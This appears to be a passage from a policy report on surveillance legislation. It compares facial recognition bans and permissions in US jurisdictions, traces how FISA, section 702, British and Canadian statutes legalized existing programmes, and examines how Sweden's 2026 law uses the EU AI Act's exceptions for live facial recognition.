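Local police departments in Virginia hardly used facial recognition in the years after 2022, even though they could, which also weakens the claim that the ban had deprived them of an important tool. Twenty-two departments told officials they had never considered it because it would not be useful for the cases they usually handled. The comparison is imperfect, since the regional system had also served police in Maryland and Washington, D.C. A short ban may also close a shared system that nobody rebuilds.

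The end date of 1 July 2026 that put campus police back under the 2021 ban also applied to the section of the code covering the State Police. The State Police had no earlier ban to return to, so when their permission expired, the limits attached to it expired too.

### New Orleans: police outside every rule

New Orleans police denied for years that they used facial recognition. In December 2020, a month after the news site The Lens reported that they did, the city council banned it, according to The Lens' *New Orleans City Council bans facial recognition, predictive policing*. Metz reported in *First, they banned facial recognition. Now they're not so sure* that six of the seven members voted for the ban and one was absent.

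The city then recorded 67 percent more homicides over two years than in the previous two, and the police superintendent asked the council to repeal the ban. On 21 July 2022 the council voted 4–2 to let officers use facial recognition, with a superior's permission, when investigating violent crimes such as murder, rape, kidnapping and robbery. The same ordinance allowed cell-site simulators, which imitate phone masts to track phones, according to Police Magazine (2022).

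Three members tried to require monthly public reports and court approval of each use, and lost in July. They succeeded soon afterwards, but only after dropping court approval and making the reports quarterly. Opponents of a permission have more bargaining power before it passes, so its conditions should be voted on at the same time.

Also in 2022, a private nonprofit, Project NOLA, added live facial recognition to its camera network in the city. About 200 of its cameras compare passing faces with a "hot list" of roughly 250 people. Some are wanted by the authorities, and the founder, a former police officer, tracks others on his own initiative. The network sent live alerts to officers, although the 2022 ordinance forbade using facial recognition as a "surveillance tool". Superintendent Anne Kirkpatrick suspended the alerts in April 2025, a month before The Washington Post revealed them.

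Kirkpatrick then asked the council to loosen the rules. According to Bolts, a proposed ordinance would have made New Orleans the first American city with a formal live facial recognition programme. Kirkpatrick argued that a city cannot protect privacy through a private business. Sarah Whittington of the ACLU of Louisiana answered that a city ordinance could not stop state or federal authorities from taking over a system the city had built. The council postponed the vote several times, and by December 2025 the proposal had stalled.

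Refusing to authorize the programme did not end it. Emails that a privacy researcher obtained show that officers were still sending photographs to Project NOLA in November 2025, seven months after the suspension. Stanley presumes this continued but has no proof. The police department dismissed the researcher's complaint, saying that sending a photograph was not a "use" of facial recognition.

Friedman's default gives police a reason to seek a statute only if they obey the law in the meantime, and New Orleans shows that they may not. Officers there used facial recognition without permission before 2022 and a forbidden form of it afterwards. Still, the limits in the 2022 ordinance gave Kirkpatrick a reason to suspend the alerts, and because the council did not then loosen those limits, the researcher still had a rule to cite. Drafters can also define "use" to include asking anyone else to run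 a search, and receiving the result, which would have helped in New Orleans.

### How many bans survive

Vermont has kept most of its ban on police use of facial recognition. Its legislators made an exception in 2021 for investigating child sex crimes, and by 2022 Vermont was the last state with a near-total ban. California's restriction covered only body cameras and other mobile devices, and it expired on 1 January 2023 because state senators had given it an end date. An attempt to make it permanent failed in the Senate. Assemblyman Phil Ting, who had co-sponsored the restriction with the ACLU's support, then proposed a law permitting police use, while the ACLU backed a rival bill to ban the technology in body cameras through 2034, according to Biometric Update's *The politics of facial recognition in the US still swings like pendulum*.

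Biometric Update's *US cities weigh value of facial recognition for police* counted about 18 city bans by the end of 2020, five more in 2021 and none in 2022 or 2023. If New Orleans, Virginia and California were the only places to drop their restrictions, roughly 20 of the original two dozen remain, including Vermont's narrower one. Virginia partially restored its ban in 2026, which adds one to that count. The number may be lower, because a small city can repeal a ban without national news coverage.

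Most of the bans that survive are therefore in cities, and many of them restrict police less than their titles suggest. *Police Say They Can Use Facial Recognition, Despite Bans* (The Markup, 2021) examined 17 bans. In six of the cities, officials said that police could still receive results from other agencies or from businesses. Pittsburgh's ordinance exempts technology that "another government entity" operates. A councilman who voted for it under protest told the meeting, "This does not stop facial recognition."

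The text of a ban does not always support the police's interpretation. In Northampton, Massachusetts, the police chief said the department could use results from outside, but the ACLU's Chad Marlow pointed out that the ban forbids spending any resources, including staff time, on the technology. In San Francisco, a regional intelligence centre answered a police bulletin in 2020 with a name it had found by face search. The Washington Post later found that the city's police had outsourced at least five attempts at a match, according to Biometric Update's *Police in US cities that ban facial recognition asking others*.

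A ban with such a gap may last partly because police have little reason to fight it. That cannot be the whole explanation, since officials admitted to no gap in 11 of the 17 bans. Portland's, the widest of them, covers shops and restaurants as well as the police, and it passed even though Amazon spent $12,000 lobbying the city. The size of the jurisdiction probably matters too, because a company looking for a national model has more to gain from changing a state's law than a small town's.

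### When each choice is better

Much of the disagreement depends on which harm a legislature fears most. If the main danger is that officers misread a match or search for an ex-partner, logs, second checks and penalties can reduce that danger. Live tracking of everyone who walks down a street is dangerous even when the software makes no mistakes, and rules protect people only as long as the officials in charge respect them.

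| Baseline | Better choice | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody uses the technology yet, and the main harm comes from its working well | Ban | Coverage of every agency and of results from outsiders |
| Agencies already use it lawfully, and the legislature will not stop them | Conditional permission | Conditions in the same bill, and someone to enforce them |
| Use is unlawful without a statute, and the only bill on offer would permit it | No new statute | Someone willing to enforce the existing law |
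| Agencies could lawfully use it but hold back for fear of the public | Ban, or no statute if a ban cannot pass | Public records that would expose a change |

Where a ban is already in place, a conditional permission can still be right if the legislature has concluded that some searches are worth allowing, but legislators should then defend the bill as a permission, not a limit. Having no statute is riskiest where police already use the technology, as they do in Britain, which has no dedicated statute.

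### Signs that a ban will not last

A ban passed by a large majority can still be reversed soon after. Virginia's House went from 99 votes for restriction to 54 for permission in about a year, and New Orleans went from 6–0 for restriction to 4–2 for permission in under two years. Legislators may support a ban because they expect to revisit it. Insurance Journal reported that after the Virginia vote, several said they had seen the 2021 law as a temporary measure to give them time to study the technology.

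The reasons given for a ban also matter, because a ban justified by error rates can lose its justification as the software improves, even if people still object to being tracked. Many of the bans on facial recognition relied on studies showing that the software identified Black people less accurately. By 2022 federal researchers had reported large gains in accuracy, and Department of Homeland Security tests found little variation by skin tone or gender, though another federal agency still found that major tools failed disproportionately on African Americans.

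Exempting an agency also weakens a ban, because the ban's opponents can present a conditional permission as a way to limit that agency, as Leftwich did with the State Police. Surovell pointed out that the 2021 law did not stop the State Police from using the technology on behalf of local police.

Adam Schwartz of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told Metz that the reversals of 2022 were a "pendulum swing" from fear of surveillance towards fear of crime. But by April 2026 a growing number of American governments were slowing, restricting or dropping police technologies, according to New Jersey State Policy Lab's *Slowing Down Artificial Intelligence in Policing* (2026). Federal money can push cities the other way, though New Orleans decided in August 2026 not to apply to a $300 million programme that pays for high-tech policing in cities that cooperate with mass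 deportation (Ludwig, 2026, *Trump Wants “Model Cities” With High-Tech Police. New Orleans Just Said “No”*). A city with a ban might still accept such an offer during a budget crisis.

A drafter can remove some of these weaknesses by leaving out the end date, covering every agency and forbidding officers to request or act on someone else's search. That last provision gives police more reason to campaign for repeal, because they can no longer get results from a neighbouring force.

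## Ask whether the bill legalizes a programme already running

The ordinance that stalled in New Orleans in 2025 would have authorized live facial recognition after police had received live alerts in violation of the city's rules. Intelligence agencies have followed the same sequence on a larger scale. An agency starts a programme in secret, relying on a disputed reading of the law. A leak, a lawsuit or an official inquiry exposes it. The legislature then passes a reform statute that keeps the programme and adds conditions, such as a judge's approval or an annual report.

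Such a statute can win support from critics who want its conditions, an agency that wants firm legal ground, and companies that helped the agency and want protection from lawsuits. The agency can also point to cases in which the existing programme helped and warn about the harm of ending it, which it couldn't do if it were proposing a new one.

Scholars disagree about how regularly legislatures respond to unlawful surveillance by legalizing it. Ogasawara (2022), in *Legalizing Illegal Mass Surveillance*, argues that lawmakers in the United States, Japan and Canada have mostly done so since 2001. In *Indiscriminate Data Surveillance*, Friedman and Citron argue nearly the opposite about Congress, finding that when events forced Congress to act on the mass collection of Americans' data, it ordered the collection to stop. The American record contains good examples for both sides.

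### From FISA to section 702

In 1975 and 1976 the Church Committee reported that the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, had obtained copies of millions of international telegrams from three American companies over 30 years. The NSA had also searched international traffic for the names of Americans who opposed the Vietnam War, and the FBI had tapped Martin Luther King's telephones.

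Congress responded with the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA). Presidents had claimed a power to tap foreign agents inside the United States without a warrant, and the Supreme Court had left that claim undecided in *Keith*. Under FISA, with narrow exceptions, the government needed an order from a new secret court, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court. A judge had to find probable cause that the target was a foreign power or its agent, and that the target was using the telephone line to be tapped. Congress therefore allowed this kind of wiretapping to continue, but the attorney general could generally no longer approve it alone.

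FISA's exclusivity clause made the Act and the ordinary wiretap law the "exclusive means" of conducting electronic surveillance. Congress backed the clause by making it a crime for officials to conduct such surveillance "except as authorized by statute". The Act also let the president wiretap without a court order for 15 days after Congress declared war.

In October 2001, after the September 11 attacks, President George W. Bush secretly let the NSA bypass the court. The agency intercepted calls and emails between the United States and other countries when its staff had reason to think that one party belonged to al-Qaeda or an allied group. It also gathered telephone and internet records in bulk. The New York Times revealed the interception in December 2005. The Justice Department replied that Congress had authorized the surveillance by statute in its 2001 resolution on military force, and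 that FISA would be unconstitutional if it stopped the president from ordering such surveillance in wartime. The first argument was weak, since the 15-day rule showed that Congress had already considered wartime wiretapping. No court settled the matter. A federal judge in Detroit ruled the programme unlawful in 2006, but an appeals court dismissed the case a year later because the plaintiffs could not show that the NSA had monitored them.

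The exclusivity clause did not stop the programme, but it made the government's legal position uncomfortable enough that officials moved each part of the programme under FISA court orders between 2004 and 2007. In January 2007 one of the court's judges approved the interception of calls and emails. When the orders came up for renewal that spring, another judge read FISA more strictly, and the government asked Congress for a new law.

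The Protect America Act of August 2007 left the exclusivity clause in place but redefined "electronic surveillance" to exclude surveillance "directed at" a person whom officials reasonably believed to be abroad. The clause therefore no longer applied to such surveillance. The Act expired in February 2008. That July, Congress passed the FISA Amendments Act, whose section 702 gave the programme a longer-lasting legal basis.

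Under section 702, the attorney general and the Director of National Intelligence could compel American communications companies to hand over the messages of foreigners abroad. The *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (ODNI, 2026) explains how the two kinds of FISA authority differ and gives the number of targets under each.

| | Individual FISA order | Section 702 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can be a target | A foreign power or its agent, including an American | A foreigner whom officials reasonably believe to be abroad |
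| Who approves each target | A judge | Intelligence officials |
| What officials must show | Probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent and uses the line or account | A reasonable expectation that the target has, receives or will communicate foreign intelligence |
| What the court reviews | Each application | Subject categories and written procedures, once a year |
| Targets in 2025 | 606 | 349,823 |

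The roughly 349,000 targets in the last row are not a count of the individual orders that section 702 spared the government. FISA never required an order to monitor a foreigner from outside the United States, and many of these targets may never communicate with an American. ODNI also counts two accounts as two targets unless officials know that the same person uses both. The more important change was that section 702 removed the individual order FISA had required when the NSA used a cable on American soil to collect calls and messages between a foreign target and someone in the United States.

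Whether section 702 looks like a limit depends on the baseline, as with the wiretap law of 1968. Compared with the 1978 Act, it removed the judge from the choice of individual targets. Compared with Bush's programme, it added court approval of the procedures and forbade officials to target Americans or to use a foreign target as a pretext for monitoring someone in the United States. Section 702 also dropped the programme's required link to al-Qaeda, so the NSA could seek any foreign intelligence in a category the court had approved.

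Some parts of the 2008 Act were restrictive by any comparison. The government now needed a judge's order to target an American overseas, where the attorney general's approval had previously been enough. Congress also rewrote the exclusivity clause so that only an "express statutory authorization" could open another route, which ruled out the argument that the military force resolution had opened one. A drafter who wants an exclusivity clause can copy that wording, but should also protect the definitions it depends on, because Congress got round the 1978 clause by changing one.

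The 2008 Act also shielded companies from lawsuits over past surveillance. In 2006 Mark Klein, a retired AT&T technician, had produced documents about a secret NSA room in a company building in San Francisco, where a device copied customers' traffic. Customers sued. The Act required courts to dismiss such cases if the attorney general certified that the president had authorized the company's help, that the help was otherwise lawful, or that it had never happened. This ended more than 40 lawsuits, according to Ogasawara, who argues that such immunity rewards lawbreaking and undermines the rule against retroactive laws. Supporters argued that the companies had relied on official assurances and might refuse to help in a real emergency if courts punished them. Even if that is right, the immunity prevented judges from deciding whether the original programme had been legal. If a bill protects those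 who took part in a programme, that is good evidence that its sponsors doubt the programme was lawful.

Congress treated telephone records differently. In June 2013 Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, revealed that the agency was still collecting records of Americans' calls in bulk, by then under a FISA court order. In 2015 a federal appeals court held that the statute the government relied on did not allow this, and Congress banned the bulk collection. The NSA could still ask companies for records connected with a particular number if the FISA court approved. This is the strongest evidence for Friedman and Citron's view that section 702 is "An Exception That Proves the Rule". Their distinction is reasonable, because section 702 requires officials to pick foreign targets one by one and does not allow them to collect everyone's data. But much also depends on whom a programme targets, since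 Congress was more willing to end the programme that collected data on Americans directly than the one that reached them through foreigners.

### Britain: from telephone taps to bulk interception

Parliament passed the Interception of Communications Act 1985 in response to *Malone*. The Act required most warrants to name a person or an address, but it let a minister authorize interception of "external" communications, those sent or received outside the country, without naming anyone. In 2008 the European Court of Human Rights found that this part of the Act gave officials almost unlimited discretion, because the rules for choosing which messages to examine were secret.

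By then Parliament had replaced the 1985 Act with the Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000, or RIPA, partly because the government had lost another case in the European court. The court ruled in 1997 that no British law governed the tapping of a senior police officer's office telephone, because the 1985 Act did not cover private networks such as office switchboards. RIPA covered them, so the government had again responded to a ruling that its tapping lacked a legal basis by creating one.

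RIPA also kept the untargeted warrants for external communications. These warrants covered more as people moved their conversations online, though the text of the law stayed the same. In 2014 Charles Farr, a senior Home Office official, explained in a court case that a British user's Google search or public Facebook post could count as external because it went to a server abroad. Few members of Parliament could have foreseen this in 2000.

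Snowden's documents showed in 2013 that GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, was copying huge amounts of internet traffic from fibre-optic cables and storing it for up to three days. The government would not confirm the programme but defended bulk interception as lawful under RIPA. In November 2015 it published a draft bill to replace the scattered surveillance powers. That day the Home Secretary, Theresa May, acknowledged that the intelligence agencies had also been collecting telephone records in bulk, under a vague power in a 1984 telecommunications statute. A British tribunal later held that this collection had breached the European Convention on Human Rights while it was secret.

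The Investigatory Powers Act 2016 kept all of these practices. It authorized bulk interception, bulk collection of communications records, bulk hacking, and the use of large sets of personal data, mostly about people of no interest to the agencies. It added a "double lock", under which a judicial commissioner must approve a minister's warrant. It also created a new power to make internet companies store records of the online services each customer connects to, for up to a year.

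The European court gave its final ruling on RIPA in *Big Brother Watch* in 2021. It found that Britain's bulk interception had violated the right to privacy because ministers had approved the warrants with no independent body involved, applications had not described the kinds of search terms analysts would use, and analysts had not needed prior internal approval for search terms tied to an identifiable person. But the court held that bulk interception was not a violation in itself, because states have wide discretion to decide that they need it. States must provide safeguards from the initial authorization to an independent review afterwards. One judge, Paulo Pinto de Albuquerque, wrote in a partial dissent that the majority had opened the gates to an electronic "Big Brother" in Europe.

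The ruling therefore had much the same effect as *Malone*. It condemned what Britain had done and listed the conditions under which governments could do it. The conditions are real limits, and the 2016 Act had already met the first by adding judicial approval. But a court that objects to a lack of safeguards will usually accept the practice once they are added, so campaigners are unlikely to end a practice through a lawsuit alone.

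### Canada: repeated attempts

Canada's parliament at first refused to legalize secret surveillance. A bill introduced in 2005 would have given the police and intelligence agencies access to internet subscribers' details without a warrant and required companies to build networks that the state could tap. That bill and a series of similar ones up to 2012 failed amid opposition from the public and some telecommunications companies. Meanwhile, in 2005, the defence minister secretly approved a programme in which Canada's signals intelligence agency collected metadata, such as the time and location of people's communications. Another minister renewed it in 2011, and the public learned of it only in 2013.

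Laws followed soon afterwards. Ogasawara describes a 2014 statute on cyberbullying that let companies voluntarily give the police subscriber details without a warrant. The Supreme Court of Canada had ruled that June, in *R. v. Spencer*, that the police needed a warrant even when a company was willing to help. In 2013 a federal judge, Richard Mosley, found that the Canadian Security Intelligence Service had hidden from him its plan to have foreign agencies intercept Canadians' communications abroad. A 2015 statute then allowed judges to authorize the service's overseas operations even where they would break foreign law. A second statute that year let the service take measures to "reduce" security threats, but required a judge's warrant if the measures would violate Canada's Charter of Rights and Freedoms.

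The Liberal party won the 2015 election after promising to repair that second statute. Its 2019 reform created a new review agency and an Intelligence Commissioner to oversee the security services. The same law gave the signals agency a new mandate to carry out cyberattacks abroad.

Ogasawara concludes that intelligence agencies first carry out illegal surveillance and then influence lawmakers to rewrite the law. The sequence fits, but it does not prove that the agencies wrote or drove the bills, and the government could also claim that terrorist attacks had created a real need. The account also understates how much resistance mattered. Open debate defeated the subscriber-data bills for seven years, and *Spencer* survived the statute. The 2019 law may be the most useful Canadian example for a drafter, because it put the new power in the same text as oversight provisions that are easy to support.

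### Collection rose while recorded FBI searches fell

Surveillance under section 702 has grown by one measure, the number of targets. ODNI reported 129,080 targets in 2017, according to HSToday's *ODNI Releases Annual Transparency Report on Use of National Security Authorities*. The figure was 268,590 in 2023, 291,824 in 2024 and 349,823 in 2025, a 20 percent rise in the last year. It has risen every year since ODNI began to publish it, except in 2020, when the pandemic probably reduced it. ODNI attributes changes to world events, technology and intelligence priorities, among other causes, so the growth shows that the statute's conditions did not keep collection from growing, but not that the statute caused more surveillance.

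The main evidence for the other side is the FBI's use of the collected messages. Messages between Americans and foreign targets enter the database, and agents can search it for an American's name, phone number or email address without a warrant. The FBI holds material on only about 3 percent of section 702 targets, but its searches caused most of the controversy. In 2018 the FISA court found that they violated the Fourth Amendment in practice. Agents later searched for the names of more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign and of people arrested during protests in 2020.

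The number of searches has since fallen sharply. The figures come from the Justice Department inspector general's *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Querying Practices* (2025), except for the latest, which is from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence.

| Year to November | FBI searches for Americans' data | New rules during the year |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 852,894 | |
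| 2021 | 2,964,643 | Searches exclude section 702 data unless the agent opts in; lawyers approve batches of 100 or more |
| 2022 | 119,383 | Senior approval for searches on politicians, journalists and other sensitive subjects |
| 2023 | 57,094 | Penalties for repeated errors; lawyers approve every batch |
| 2024 | 5,518 | Statute of April 2024: prior approval and an audit for every search on an American |
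| 2025 | 7,413 | |

The 2021 figure is a poor starting point because a single investigation into foreign hackers accounted for most of that year's increase. Between 2022 and 2025 the count fell by 111,970. Of that fall, 62,289, or 56 percent, had come by November 2023, before the April 2024 statute that renewed section 702. The government has credited that statute with the drop in 2024.

The true share is probably much higher, because the 2024 count includes 141 days before the statute took effect. Even if agents ran all 5,518 of that year's searches in those 141 days, their pace would have been only about 14,300 searches a year, against 119,383 in 2022. So unless those months were unusually quiet, roughly 94 percent or more of the fall came before the statute.

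Congress may still deserve some credit, because section 702 was due to expire at the end of 2023 and the FBI had reason to improve its record before the vote. But the inspector general traces most of the early changes to orders from the FISA court and from Justice Department leaders. The statute then wrote many of them into law, including the opt-in rule and the approval of batches, which protects them from a later director who might want to drop them. But the statute did not list academics among its sensitive subjects, so the FBI dropped its earlier requirement that a lawyer approve searches connected with them. A drafter who turns an agency's existing rules into law can avoid this by stating that the list is a minimum.

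Nobody has studied why searches fell. Staff told DOJ OIG that colleagues disliked the paperwork and constant audits, and feared "FISA jail", their name for the penalties. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026), written by the staff of a federal watchdog, treats the decline as a sign that the rules deter unnecessary searches, but warns that agents may also be missing threats. It also reports that the FBI's searches on sensitive subjects rose from 227 in 2024 to 839 in 2025. The number of search terms for Americans at the NSA, the CIA and the National Counterterrorism Center roughly doubled, from 3,755 in 2023 to 7,724 in 2025.

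The recent FBI counts are also incomplete. In August 2024 Justice Department lawyers learned that agents could use a filter to find the people in contact with a target and read their messages. The system did not record this as a search, so nobody approved, logged or audited it. The FBI switched the filter off in early 2025 and later restored it with the usual controls. Just Security's *The Truth Behind Section 702 Query Statistics*, which argues for a warrant requirement, concludes that the real totals for 2024 and 2025 are unknown. The Brennan Center, a legal institute that also campaigns for a warrant requirement, cites press reports that a classified 2026 court opinion describes a similar tool still in use at the FBI, and others at the NSA and the CIA.

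These gaps weaken the claim that the FBI now makes only a few thousand searches a year, but they probably do not explain the whole fall. The filter only narrowed the results of an earlier search, and agents may also have used it in the years with high counts. The evidence supports the conclusion that internal rules, most of them older than the 2024 statute, sharply reduced one agency's recorded searches, while the collection that Congress wrote into law in 2008 kept growing.

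### The test: does the bill end, narrow or keep each practice?

To find out whether a bill legalizes an existing programme, a drafter can list every practice disclosed by leaks, court rulings, audits or official statements, and mark whether the bill ends, narrows or keeps each one. The list should break each programme into its practices, because a bill can end some and keep others. It should also record whether each practice was lawful before the bill, since a bill that keeps an unlawful practice authorizes it. For the laws in this section, the list would look like this.

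| Disclosed practice | Lawful before? | Statute | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tapping foreign agents in the US without a warrant | Unsettled | FISA, 1978 | Narrows: a judge approves each target |
| Intercepting calls between the US and suspected al-Qaeda members abroad without an order | Not on FISA's terms, though the government disagreed | FISA Amendments Act, 2008 | Keeps: adds yearly court review, drops the al-Qaeda limit |
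| Targeting Americans abroad without a judge's order | Yes, with the attorney general's approval | FISA Amendments Act, 2008 | Narrows: a judge approves each target |
| Collecting Americans' telephone records in bulk | No, according to a federal appeals court | USA FREEDOM Act, 2015 | Ends: allows narrower requests to companies |
| Searching section 702 data for Americans without a warrant | Yes within limits that the FBI often broke | Renewal of section 702, 2024 | Narrows: adds approvals and audits, but no warrant |
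| Intercepting cable traffic in bulk in Britain | Under British law, but not under the European Convention | Investigatory Powers Act, 2016 | Keeps: adds a judge's approval |
| Collecting telephone records in bulk in Britain | Not while it was secret | Investigatory Powers Act, 2016 | Keeps: adds a judge's approval |

"Keeps" is not always a reason to vote against a bill, since the British and American statutes both gave courts a larger role than they had in the secret programmes. But the sponsor should still offer evidence that the practice works, as if the agency were asking for it for the first time. Presenting only the new conditions encourages legislators to compare the bill with the secret programme instead of with the law that the programme bypassed.

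The list will also show which powers in the bill match no disclosed practice. Such a power may be new, like Britain's internet connection records or Canada's cyberattack mandate, or it may cover something the agency is already doing in secret. British legislators learned about the bulk telephone records only when the government published its draft bill, and by then the government had set the terms of the debate. Before it starts drafting, a committee can ask for a signed list of current practices, in a closed session if necessary.

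The list also needs to mark current practices that the bill doesn't mention. If neither the bill nor existing law forbids a practice, the bill leaves it in place. In New Orleans, the list would have needed separate entries for the live alerts and for the photographs that officers sent to Project NOLA.

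## Read each exception as a grant of power

A list of an agency's current practices doesn't show what it could do with a power nobody has used yet. In a bill that looks like a ban, such powers are usually in the exceptions. A drafter can find them by rewriting each exception as a permission. "No agency shall scan faces live except to find a missing person" becomes "An agency may scan faces live to find a missing person." If legislators would want to debate the second sentence, they should debate the exception.

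Sweden has in effect done this rewriting with the European Union's AI Act. Article 5 of the Act bans police from identifying people remotely and in real time in public places unless this is strictly necessary for one of three objectives. In May 2026 Sweden's parliament, the Riksdag, approved a law that states the exception as a permission. Section 4 of the law, *Lag om användning av AI-system för ansiktsigenkänning i realtid för brottsbekämpande ändamål* (Svensk författningssamling, 2026), allows police to use real-time facial recognition if this is absolutely necessary for one of five purposes, which closely follow the EU's three objectives.

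### What Article 5 bans and allows

Article 5 took effect on 2 February 2025. Its ban on live identification covers law enforcement in publicly accessible spaces, such as streets and stations, and the text in *Article 5 Prohibited AI practices* has exceptions for:

- searching for specific victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, and for missing people;
- preventing a specific and imminent threat to life or physical safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack, which may be present or only foreseeable;
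- locating or identifying a person suspected of a listed offence, in order to investigate, prosecute or carry out a sentence.

The third exception is less narrow than it looks. A recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, describes all these situations as "exhaustively listed and narrowly defined" (Springlex, 2024), and the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* also calls the exceptions narrow. But the third exception's list, in Annex II, has 16 entries, which run from terrorism and murder to drug trafficking, environmental crime and taking part in a criminal organisation connected with any of the others. The offence must carry a maximum sentence of at least four years in the country concerned, so a state can bring a listed crime within the exception by raising its maximum sentence to four years.

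Police may use a system only to confirm the identity of someone they are specifically looking for. They must first assess its effect on fundamental rights and register it in an EU database. They may not make a decision that harms a person based solely on a match, and they must notify regulators of every use.

Each use also needs prior approval from a judicial authority or an independent administrative one. In urgent cases, police can start without approval if they request it within 24 hours. If the authority refuses, they must stop at once and delete the data and the results. The 24-hour limit applies only to the request, so a search can run longer while the authority considers it. Police could also start and finish a search during a football match before anyone outside the force had reviewed it.

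The exceptions take effect in a member state only if it passes its own law. A state can adopt all, some or none of them, and can set stricter rules. Another recital states that the AI Act is not intended to supply the legal basis for police to process personal data. If a country's parliament passes no such law, the ban applies in full and its police cannot rely on Article 5 as an authorization.

Yet Article 5 also gives governments a nearly finished bill, with purposes, an offence list and an approval procedure that EU institutions have already accepted. A minister who copies it can answer objections by pointing out that the bill stays within EU limits.

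### Where the exceptions came from

The European Commission included three exceptions in its first draft of the AI Act in April 2021. The draft took its list of 32 offences from the European arrest warrant, and an offence only had to carry a maximum sentence of at least three years to qualify. In December 2022 the Council, where national governments sit, proposed adding threats to critical infrastructure and letting states choose further offences with a maximum sentence of at least five years.

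The European Parliament voted in June 2023 for a full ban on live biometric surveillance in public. It gave up that position in December, according to Biometric Update's *EU's provisional AI Act deal limits remote biometrics use after marathon negotiation*. Biometric Update's *Real time remote biometrics banned in EU with final green light* reports that negotiators settled the technical details in early February 2024 and Parliament passed the text in March.

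The exceptions came from the Commission, and governments tried to widen them. Parliament did not get a full ban, but the final offence list is half as long as the Commission's and the sentence threshold is a year higher. Whether that was a good compromise depends on how governments use the exceptions.

### Sweden's law

Sweden's government proposed its law on 20 March 2025, less than seven weeks after the ban took effect. Kazimir Åberg, a legal expert at the justice ministry, had prepared the proposal in six months, according to Inside Telecom's *Svensk politi bør få bruke automatisk ansiktsgjenkjenning, foreslår ekspert*. The government said police needed effective tools to fight gang crime, according to Reuters' *Swedish government proposes bill to allow police to use AI face-recognition* (2025). Biometric Update's *Sweden authorizes police use of live facial recognition* reported that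 gang shootings had killed 23 bystanders and wounded 30 over three years.

The government did not design the bill around shootings, however. *Polisens användning av AI för ansiktsigenkänning i realtid*, the report of the Riksdag's justice committee (Justitieutskottet), records its conclusion that police should be able to use the technology as far as possible within the limits of the AI Act. In *Promemorian (Ds 2025:7) Polisens användning av AI för ansiktsigenkänning i realtid* (2025), the Swedish Prosecution Authority (Åklagarmyndigheten) welcomed the bill's use of the room the AI Act allows, which it thought obviously important.

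Lagrådet, the council of senior judges that reviews Swedish bills, objected to this breadth. According to a dissent by Ulrika Liljeberg of the Centre Party, it found that the bill went considerably further than necessary to counter serious violence, above all shootings and bombings among criminals. The law covers every crime on the EU list that meets the sentence threshold, whereas a law written for that problem might have listed only murder and explosives offences.

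The EU text also weakened opposition to having a law at all. Sveriges advokatsamfund, the Swedish bar association, did not object in principle to a national law, because the AI Act already applied in Sweden and provided for the exception. Civil Rights Defenders, a human rights group, opposed the bill, warning that restrictions on rights come to seem normal and then escalate. On the justice committee, only the Centre Party wanted to reject the bill outright, while the Left Party and the Greens asked for stronger safeguards.

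The Swedish law authorizes every purpose on its list, where a ban had applied since February 2025. The table compares the law's conditions with those in Article 5.

| Point | Article 5 | Sweden's law | Sweden compared with the EU text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victims and missing people | Victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation; any missing person | Similar victims; a missing person only if police suspect a crime | Narrower |
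| Threats | Imminent threat to life or safety, or a foreseeable terrorist attack | Imminent risk that a particular person will commit a serious crime that endangers others | Narrower |
| Suspects | Listed offence with a maximum of at least four years | The same, on reasonable suspicion; also where attempt, preparation or conspiracy can carry four years | Possibly wider |
| Convicted people | To carry out a sentence for a listed offence | The same | Same |
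| Necessity | Strictly necessary and proportionate | Absolutely necessary and proportionate | Same |
| Approval | Judicial or independent administrative authority | Court for investigation and prosecution; prosecutor for prevention, detection and sentences | Depends on prosecutors' independence |
| Duration | No longer than strictly necessary | The same, and at most one month per permit | Stricter |
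| Area | No wider than strictly necessary | The same | Same |
| Urgent use | Request approval within 24 hours | The same, with a review even if the use has already ended | Stricter |
| Rights assessment | Before use | Before first use | Same |
| EU registration | Before use, or soon after in urgent cases | No duty until a date the government sets | Missing for now |
| Report to regulators | Every use | Every use, under a government ordinance | Same |
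| Notice to the person found | None | After an investigation or prosecution, with exceptions | Added |
| Decisions based on a match alone | Forbidden if they harm the person | No provision | Same, because the EU rule applies directly |

Sweden's law is narrower than Article 5 in some respects. Police cannot use the system to look for a person with dementia who has wandered off, though Article 5 would let them. The law adds a one-month limit and requires notice to the person found, but the limit applies to each permit and the law does not forbid a new application. Åklagarmyndigheten, the Swedish prosecution authority, also welcomed a remark in the ministry's memorandum that a permit may sometimes have to cover the whole country.

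The law's title mentions only facial recognition, but the law also covers identification by voice or movement. Its threshold for a "serious" future crime is fairly low, since Justitieutskottet says the starting point is a concrete crime that would merit at least six months in prison.

The offence list is imprecise because the law refers to the EU annex. Article 5 requires national rules to specify which of the listed offences police may use the technology for. Prosecutors warned that it is not always easy to tell which Swedish crimes match the annex, and asked the Riksdag to list them. They argued that officials would need such a list in urgent cases, and that the agencies would have to write one if the legislature did not. For example, the English version of the annex has "organised or armed robbery", while the committee's Swedish summary has organised theft or armed robbery.

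### A minimum that became a maximum

Swedish officials also used Article 5 to argue against adding safeguards. The ministry's memorandum proposed telling people that police had identified them. Åklagarmyndigheten opposed this, partly because notice takes a lot of staff time and partly because the AI Act did not require it. The Riksdag kept the notice for investigations and prosecutions but not for preventive work. When the Left Party and the Greens asked for a right to appeal, the committee's majority replied that the AI Act did not require one and agreed that a prosecutor's permit should therefore be final. A court's decision can be appealed, but only the prosecutor is a party to the case.

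The disagreement over safeguards depended on how a live search is classified. The government and the prosecutors called it an investigative method that analyses pictures police already have. They considered it less intrusive than secret surveillance such as wiretapping, so they saw no need for the court hearing to include a public representative, a lawyer who speaks for privacy interests in secret surveillance cases. The Left Party and the Greens answered that without one, nobody argues the other side. Prosecutors conceded that a live search adds a sensitive element, because police can find and detain the person immediately, but compared this with physical surveillance. That comparison leaves out scale, since an officer watching a square cannot check every passer-by against a photograph.

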